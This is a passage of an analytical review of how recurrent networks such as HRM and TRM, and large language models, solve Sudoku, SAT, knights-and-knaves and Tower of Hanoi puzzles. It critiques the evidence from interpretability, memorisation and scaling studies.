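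Ren and Liu compare the 96.9% with TRM's published score, which comes from one run per puzzle. Augmented HRM needs about 100 runs per puzzle if every version of the puzzle goes through every checkpoint. TRM scored slightly higher with that many noisy runs.

They also take the gains as evidence that HRM guesses, since a person who reasons carefully through a problem gains less from repeated attempts. This argument is weak because conventional SAT solvers, which work with exact rules, also benefit from repeated attempts. These solvers regularly abandon a search and restart it in a different order, since an unlucky early choice can waste an enormous amount of time.

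HRM was trained on relabelled puzzles, yet giving it the same puzzles with the digits relabelled in nine new ways raised its accuracy by 18.2 points. Its success often depends on how the digits are labelled, as it does for the networks of Salvatori and Forasassi.

On HRM's maze task, the same methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and the checkpoints alone accounted for nearly all of the gain (92.1%). HRM usually found a path within its first few steps or not at all. Most failures came from instability at the end of the run. False fixed points were rare, so the idea that the network gets trapped by wrong answers fits Sudoku better than mazes.

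### What HRM's states carry

Rodrigues and Kang, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined which parts of HRM's state its answers depend on. They first trained simpler networks for comparison. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer without recurrence solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% probably overstates the recurrent transformer's accuracy somewhat, because it comes from the best of four checkpoints, chosen on the same 500 puzzles. The other three solved 25% to 34%. The result still agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding that the hierarchy is unnecessary.

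Rodrigues and Kang then used ablation, which means removing part of a network's state and measuring how much its performance falls. HRM normally got 81.8% of all 81 cells right, givens included. Setting either the slow or the fast part of its state to zero at every outer step lowered this to 62.5%. The transformer without recurrence scored about 61%, so the ablated HRM did about as well as if its repeated steps had contributed nothing.

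Zeroing the slow part at a single step lowered the score by between 6.8 points, at the first step, and 26.0 points, at the last. Zeroing the fast part at a single step lowered it by at most one point. So the slow part holds the developing answer on Sudoku.

Another test used patching, which copies a state from one run into another. Replacing the slow part of HRM's state at step 4 with the slow part from a different puzzle lowered the share of correct cells from 78.3% to about 18%. Copying only the givens would have scored about 31%, so HRM must have overwritten many of them. Its output moved towards the constraints of the other puzzle.

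This result is striking because HRM had eleven steps left and received the original puzzle again at each one. A procedure that regularly checked its grid against the givens would have corrected the mismatch. HRM recovers much better from an erased state. Zeroing the slow part as late as step 12 lowered performance by only 13 points.

In mazes, the two parts have different roles. Patching in the fast part from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, while patching the slow part had little effect until the last step. The division into slow planning and fast detailed work that inspired HRM's design therefore doesn't describe both tasks.

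### Decoding violations and removing them

Rodrigues and Kang trained probes, the simple classifiers that Kniazev and Fijalkow also used, to predict whether the digit in a cell occurred more than once in its row, column or box. The probes were right for about 74% of cells at the first step and 87–88% at the last. A linear probe works by measuring how far the state z extends in one direction w. To test whether HRM uses this direction, they removed it:

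$$z\leftarrow z-(z^{T}w)\,w,$$

where w has length 1. If z is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), for instance, the result is (0, 4). After the removal, the probe gives every cell the same reading. HRM's accuracy barely changed, and removing random directions did about as much harm. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a probe can find information in a network without identifying what the network's computation depends on.

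That conclusion is sound, but the probes are weaker evidence about the presence of constraints than an accuracy near 90% suggests. One probe predicted whether each cell was correct and reached 82.5% accuracy at the last step. About 82% of HRM's cells are correct by then, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well. The violation probes have a similar problem, because most cells in the final grids probably violate no constraint.

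The three violation probes also had almost the same direction, with an average cosine between them of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). A single wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid breaks a row, a column and a box rule together, so the probes could all be reading one general signal that something is wrong. The results therefore give no evidence that HRM represents the three kinds of rule separately.

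The removal test is also limited because HRM's state has 512 numbers for each cell, and the same information can be spread over many directions. Removing one direction may leave information about violations that a new probe could still find and HRM could still use. A stricter test would be to repeat the removal until no probe succeeds, or to overwrite the information, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did with their transformer.

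Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder to look for important features. This is a second network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered HRM's cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. They infer that the computation is spread across the state rather than concentrated in a few features.

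Much of the damage may come from passing the state through the autoencoder, which reproduces it imperfectly, rather than from removing features. Rodrigues and Kang compared both results with untouched runs, so both losses include any damage from this step. Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features came from the whole set, about 44 of every 50 were almost always zero already, and removing them could have had little effect. In a version of HRM trained with fuller gradients, the two losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points, which also suggests a common cause. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing any features would test this.

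### Guessing, unfinished computation or refinement

Three descriptions of these recurrent networks have come out of this work:

| Description | Source | Network | Course of a successful run | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Ren and Liu | HRM | no progress for many steps, then a jump | the state wanders or gets trapped |
| Unfinished computation | Krishna and colleagues | TRM | a solution after anything from a few to hundreds of steps | the run usually ends too early |
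| Constraint-aware refinement | Rodrigues and Kang | HRM | steady improvement of one candidate answer | the state doesn't converge |

The clearest evidence against steady refinement comes from following single puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang rely mainly on averages, which look the same whether the answer to each puzzle improves gradually or the answers to different puzzles jump at different times. For example, freezing the slow part of the state from step 1 onwards lowered the score by 9.1 points, and freezing it later lowered the score less. Sudden solutions would also produce this pattern, because the network would already have solved more puzzles by the later steps. TRM also changes abruptly when it finds a solution.

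At least one related network can solve a puzzle gradually. Sapunov shows a puzzle on which a recurrent transformer had 31, 53, 60 and 74 of the 81 cells right in successive steps before it solved the grid. This single example shows that repeated steps do not have to produce jumps.

Running a network for longer helps distinguish unfinished runs from permanently trapped ones. Krishna and colleagues solved more than two thirds of TRM's initial failures this way. *Resample the Answer* (2026), a study of where extra computation helps such networks most, reports that longer runs solved a similar share of failures on Sudoku-Extreme, 73.8%, so permanent traps can explain at most 26.2% of the failures there. On PPBench, another puzzle benchmark, longer runs solved only 15.6% of failures. The balance between unfinished and trapped runs evidently depends on the puzzles.

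Some runs do seem to be stuck. Resampling the part of the state that holds the current answer fixed 56.8% of the Sudoku-Extreme failures that remained after the runs were continued, while changing only the working part of the state fixed at most 1.8%. This fits the patching experiment on HRM, in which a misleading answer state persisted even though the network kept receiving the right puzzle.

It is less clear that stuck runs sit at false fixed points. A state at a fixed point stops changing, but in TRM's unsolved runs the state kept moving up to step 512. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's failed runs also kept oscillating. They describe this as a counterpart to false fixed points, but it is closer to the wandering runs that Ren and Liu list. Ren and Liu do not report how common each kind of run is. A state that keeps circling within a small region could also look like it is staying at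 one point on a two-dimensional plot.

Many runs are consistent with both guessing and unfinished computation. If a run shows no visible progress for 60 steps and then jumps to the solution, it counts as a failure in a test that stops at step 16 and as a late success in one that runs to step 512. The two explanations differ on whether the steps before the jump make progress. Researchers could check this by taking states from early and late in those 60 steps, adding a little noise to each, and comparing how soon they reach the solution. If each step is a fresh guess, the late states should get there no sooner than the early ones.

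None of these observations excludes rule learning. A Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has about 56 blanks, and filling them with random digits would succeed less than once in 10⁵³ attempts. A network that solves half of these puzzles within 16 steps must be basing its guesses on a lot of information about which digits can go together.

HRM's failures on puzzles with one blank rule out the strongest version of the claim, that it answers every instance correctly. The effect of relabelling shows that it does not treat the digits as interchangeable. Its computation may still depend on the constraints, because removing single directions was too weak a test to rule this out.

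### A transformer that checks every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) got much further with a smaller network and a simpler problem, 2-SAT, in which every clause has exactly two conditions. They trained a two-block transformer to decide whether a formula with ten clauses and up to five variables has a solution. The training set contained 1.2 million random formulas, half of which had a solution.

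The first block's attention patterns, meaning which parts of the formula it attends to, showed that it gathers the symbols into clauses. Attention patterns didn't explain the second block, but decision trees (sequences of simple yes-or-no tests) fitted to its behaviour indicated that it evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables.

Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so checking them all is feasible. The clause "A or B" excludes the eight assignments in which both are false. Ten random clauses leave about 1.8 assignments on average, and the formula has a solution if at least one is left. A faster method for large formulas treats "A or B" as "if not A, then B" and follows such implications to see whether some variable must be both true and false, but the transformer did not need it for five variables.

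Palumbo and colleagues also set out what evidence an explanation like this requires. They write it as a program with one step for each part of the network, along with translations between the network's vectors and the program's symbols. Their main conditions, which they call axioms, amount to two kinds of check:

- *Same intermediate results*: the network's state after each part, translated into symbols, matches the program's result.
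- *Replaceable parts*: if the program's result is translated back into vectors and put in place of the network's own state, the final answer stays the same.

They apply both checks to each step separately and to all the steps so far combined, because small errors in separate steps can add up. The error rate is the share of test formulas on which a check fails. They report evidence that their explanation of the 2-SAT transformer satisfies all four resulting conditions.

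There is good evidence that the 2-SAT transformer's answers causally depend on the content of the clauses and on which assignments they exclude. However, its procedure is tied to the size of the training problems, because twenty variables would have more than a million assignments, too many for a network this small to check. Accuracy on new five-variable formulas could not have distinguished this procedure from one that follows implications.

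For HRM, the same standard would require a program that predicts which cells change at each outer step and what their new values are. "Guessing" and "refinement" are too vague to be turned into such a program.

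## Language models on logic puzzles

Researchers know exactly which puzzles HRM and the 2-SAT transformer were trained on, but they usually don't know this for large language models. The training text of a model such as GPT-4o almost certainly includes the rules of Sudoku and many solved puzzles. The prompt normally includes the rules as well, so the model doesn't need to infer them from examples. The question for language models is therefore mostly whether they can correctly apply the rules they are given to a new puzzle.

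A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. It reads the earlier steps as it writes each new one, so writing more steps adds sequential computation, much as extra outer steps do for HRM. Reasoning models are language models trained to write many such steps.

Some language models can also use tools, such as a SAT solver or a program they write. When a model uses a solver, its score mainly measures how well it translates the puzzle into the solver's input, because the solver finds the solution. The models below worked without tools unless otherwise noted.

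### Altered knights-and-knaves puzzles

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each person makes a statement, and the solver must work out everyone's role. Let Bᵢ mean "person i is a knight" and let Sᵢ be what that person says. In a solution, the two are either both true or both false for each of the N people:

$$B_i\Leftrightarrow S_i\quad\text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

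The puzzles can be written as small SAT problems. For *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates the puzzles, keeps only those with exactly one solution, and can change a puzzle slightly so that it has a different solution.

In one of their examples, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one. If Oliver is a knight, Jacob must be a knave, and Jacob's statement is false, as a knave's must be. If Oliver is a knave, Jacob's statement is false if Jacob is a knight and true if he is a knave, so neither role fits. The altered version changes one word, so that Oliver says he and Jacob are both knights, and the only solution is that they both are. The deduction is about as long as before, but a memorised answer to the original puzzle would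 be wrong.

Xie and colleagues first tested 17 models without any further training, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave everyone's role correctly. They also cite scores for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI:

| People | Random guessing | GPT-4o-mini | Best model other than o1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 63% | 70% | – |
| 3 | 12.5% | 42% | – | – |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1% | 11% | 86% |
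| 18 | 0.0004% | – | – | 67% |

A puzzle with eighteen people has 262,144 possible combinations of roles, so o1 can hardly have written them all out and must have excluded most of them in some other way. Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o-mini much less than they helped HRM. Voting over 40 attempts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 63% to 74% on puzzles with two people, but only from 1% to 2% on puzzles with eight.

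The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama3-8B, which means that they trained them further on these puzzles. They used 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to eight, and 200 for two people. In some runs the training data contained only the answers, and in others also a written deduction. To measure memorisation, they calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{puzzles solved}-\text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

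If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after the change, its score is 0.5.

After fine-tuning, the memorisation score reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. Xie and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in models without fine-tuning. However, the score cannot exceed the share of puzzles a model solves, so on new eight-person puzzles it was at most 0.11 for every model except o1.

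An unreliable solver that has memorised nothing also scores above zero. If it solves each puzzle with probability p, whether altered or not, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Unreliability alone therefore can't explain a score of 0.5, so the fine-tuned models must have relied heavily on having seen the puzzles. Lower scores in the same experiments are harder to interpret.

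Changing what someone said caused more failures than changing names or the order of the statements. However, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the words "knight" and "knave" were swapped throughout, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. This relabelling leaves the logic unchanged, like exchanging two digits in Sudoku. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept to the usual meaning of "knight". But a model that recalled the old answer would also have failed, because the swap reverses the correct answer for every person. This test alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

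### What fine-tuning taught the models

The models memorised training puzzles but also learned something that helped them solve new ones. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles paired only with their answers, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model could not have reached that score by recalling answers, and random guessing would solve only 0.4%.

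Training on written deductions generally worked better with 10,000 puzzles, but it sometimes led the model to repeat the same assumptions on two-person puzzles without ever reaching a conclusion. Like HRM on almost complete Sudoku grids, the model could solve hard puzzles and fail on much easier ones.

Two other experiments offer weaker support for the claim that the models learned to reason. In one, Llama3-8B improved even though every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. The researchers suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. But they chose at random how many roles to make wrong, from one to all of them. If each number was equally likely, an average of 60% of the roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong, and the most common answer had every role reversed. A model that fitted these answers closely would therefore have learned to reverse the roles.

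Learning the answer format may explain part of the improvement. Llama3-8B solved almost no three-person puzzles before fine-tuning, although random guessing in the right format would solve one in eight. GPT-4o-mini, which could already answer in the right format, got worse when fine-tuned only on wrong answers.

In the other experiment, they fitted probes to Llama3-8B's internal activity to distinguish true statements about a person's role from false ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the middle layers, but they measured it on the same 400 statements they had used to fit the probes. Each layer outputs 4,096 numbers, which is generally enough for a linear probe to separate 400 examples even if they are labelled at random. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is more informative, because the same kind of probe usually stayed below 90% accuracy on that model. Testing the probes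 on new puzzles would have shown whether they could tell true statements from false ones beyond those 400.

The transfer to new puzzles is the best evidence that fine-tuning taught a usable procedure, though an unreliable one that still failed on almost half of the eight-person puzzles.

### Random 3-SAT

Random formulas have no familiar story that a model could have seen in its training text. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables. They varied the ratio of clauses to variables from 1 to 11, which includes the region around 4.27 where conventional solvers take longest.

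The models received each formula either as lists of numbers or as a restaurant problem. In the restaurant version, each clause was a diner, who was satisfied if the order included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked. The model had to return an order that satisfied every diner or report that none existed.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios but solved only about 10% of the puzzles in the hard region between them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy regions.

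The four ordinary models show a pattern of results close to what educated guessing would produce. With ten variables and ten clauses, a random assignment satisfies 26% of formulas, so a slightly careful guess will often work. With 80 clauses, at most about 2% of formulas have any solution, so "no solution" is nearly always right. With 43 clauses, guessing is harder because a random assignment succeeds only 0.3% of the time and the number of clauses is no longer a good clue to whether a solution exists.

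Always answering "no solution" would probably have scored above 10% in the hard region, because about half of large random formulas near the threshold have no solution, and the share is somewhat lower for formulas this small. The ordinary models must often have returned assignments that violate a clause, errors they could have caught by checking each clause.

R1's accuracy did not depend on how many assignments satisfied the formula, whereas the other models did better when many did. R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn-SAT, a restricted form of SAT that propagation solves without guessing. It recognised satisfiable formulas well when asked only whether a solution existed, but it often could not find a satisfying assignment. A correct "yes" may come from a statistical cue, so asking for an assignment is the better test.

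Hazra and colleagues also read R1's written working and found recognisable search methods. R1 assigned a variable, followed the consequences, and returned to an earlier choice when it met a contradiction. GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and, in the failure the paper shows, declared the formula unsatisfiable at the first contradiction. R1's mistakes were mostly in carrying out the search, such as overlooking one of 48 clauses, treating a variable as still fixed after backtracking, or stopping before it had tried every branch.

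They conclude that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning". Its errors support this reading, because a careless person using the right method would make similar ones. But the written steps may not determine the answer. A stricter test would change one written step and check whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly, as patching does for a network's internal state.

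The conclusion is further limited because the formulas are small. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, which a program can try instantly, while conventional solvers handle thousands of variables. R1 also searched in a less orderly way when the same logic was presented in the restaurant version, so its method depends partly on familiar notation.

Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the restaurant problems into formulas, which a conventional SAT solver then solved. Accuracy reached about 100% at every ratio, far higher than when GPT-4 Turbo solved the problems itself. The researchers acknowledge that a simple program could also have done the translation, because the wording followed fixed templates. Translating a puzzle described in free text would be a harder test.

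### Reinforcement learning

Hazra and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain R1's lead over its base model, DeepSeek V3. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the final answers, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps. Logic puzzles suit this method because programs can generate unlimited new puzzles and check the answers.

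The comparison between R1 and V3 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working, while V3's whole output was limited to 8,000. R1's working also grew longer with the input, whereas the ordinary models' output stayed about the same length. Some of R1's advantage may come from more computation rather than better rules, as with networks that run for extra steps.

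R1's results also do not show whether gains from training on one kind of puzzle carry over to another. Hazra and colleagues describe the harder formulas only as "potentially outside its training distribution", so R1's training may have included similar problems. The transfer Xie and colleagues found was between sizes of the same puzzle and came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.

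A direct test would train a model with reinforcement learning on knights-and-knaves puzzles and then measure its accuracy on SAT and Sudoku. A second model would need the same amount of training on unrelated problems, since any reinforcement learning might teach a model to write longer responses and check its work. If the first model improved more on SAT than the second, that would be evidence that it had learned something about constraints from the puzzles and applied it to SAT.

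### Puzzles that grow until accuracy collapses

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles with longer solutions in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step: Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with jumping checkers, river crossing, and rearranging stacks of blocks. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The answer to each puzzle is a sequence of moves instead of a filled grid, so the puzzles test whether a model can keep to stated rules over many steps.

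The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as R1 with V3. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini among the models tested. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both, though the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes.

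Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of fundamental limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to the acknowledgments, replies that the tests did not separate reasoning from other things, mainly because some answers were too long for the models to write out and some puzzles had no solution.

The length objection is strongest for Tower of Hanoi, where n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution would take about 330,000 tokens. But each move follows from a simple rule, so solution length is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is to reason about.

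Even without a limit on length, small error rates add up. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time would solve ten disks without an error in about 36% of attempts, and would almost never solve fifteen. Accuracy can therefore collapse to zero even if the model knows the rule and applies it almost perfectly.

But length does not explain everything. In the blog post *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach notes that reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning as puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even with tokens to spare. They also collapsed at the same size when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. Critics answer that the models decline to write out hundreds of steps. This may be true, but a model that stops with tokens left has not reached a hard limit. The failure with the algorithm supplied suggests that the models have trouble carrying out the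 steps, not discovering them.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct wherever it applies, since no model should lose marks for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. River crossing puzzles can easily be impossible. In the classic version with jealous couples, a boat that holds three people can take at most five couples across. Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so the objection doesn't explain the models' collapse on that puzzle.

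Both objections undermine the claim that a score of zero shows an inability to reason, but not the finding that these models could not reliably write out long solutions. Nor do they affect the advantage of reasoning models on medium puzzles, provided that those puzzles were solvable and short enough to answer.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could separate knowing an algorithm from executing it. For example, a model might write a program that prints the moves. This would be a weak test for Tower of Hanoi, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the model may recall. Asking for one move at a time, with the current position in each prompt, would be more informative. A model that chose the right move from any position would know the rule, even if its long answers were unreliable.

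### Sudoku scores and newer models

The best-known language-model scores on Sudoku-Extreme are 0% for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high. Baek and colleagues copied these scores from the papers that introduced HRM and TRM, and they infer that a large model's general training does not carry over to reasoning by constraint propagation.

A language model's low score on these puzzles is better evidence of weak search than of missing rules, since standard local search methods fail on most of them even with the exact rules. A whole-puzzle score of zero also doesn't show how many cells were right or whether the answers broke the rules. HRM and TRM trained on puzzles from the same source as the test, while the language models did not. Even with that training, an ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved almost none of the test puzzles.

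The zeros are also out of date. Baek and colleagues' table has no Sudoku scores for the later models GPT 5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models scored between 55.7% and 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, while the three models with zeros on Sudoku scored between 15.8% and 34.5%, so the later models may score above zero on Sudoku. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, published in 2026, still describes language models without special scaffolding as limited on tightly constrained problems, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025. The results on knights and knaves, 3-SAT and Tower of Hanoi are from the same two years and also provide little evidence about current models.

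If a language model scored highly on newly generated hard Sudokus without tools, that would show it can carry out a long search accurately. It would not show that the model had worked out the rules from examples, since the prompt and the training text both contain them. It also would not show that the model follows the rules in the prompt, because it might be using a routine for ordinary Sudoku that it learned in training.

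Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the rules in the prompt. For example, they could add an invented constraint to Sudoku and choose puzzles that have one solution with it and many without it. A model that ignored the new constraint would usually return a grid that is valid in ordinary Sudoku but breaks the added rule. Swapping the meanings of "knight" and "knave" was a simple test of this kind, and the fine-tuned models of 2024 failed it.

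A model with tools could pass the same test by writing a program that encodes the constraints and calls a solver. The score would then be weak evidence of the model's own ability to search. But a person could read the constraints in the program and check them against the prompt, which nobody can yet do with the weights of HRM or a large language model.
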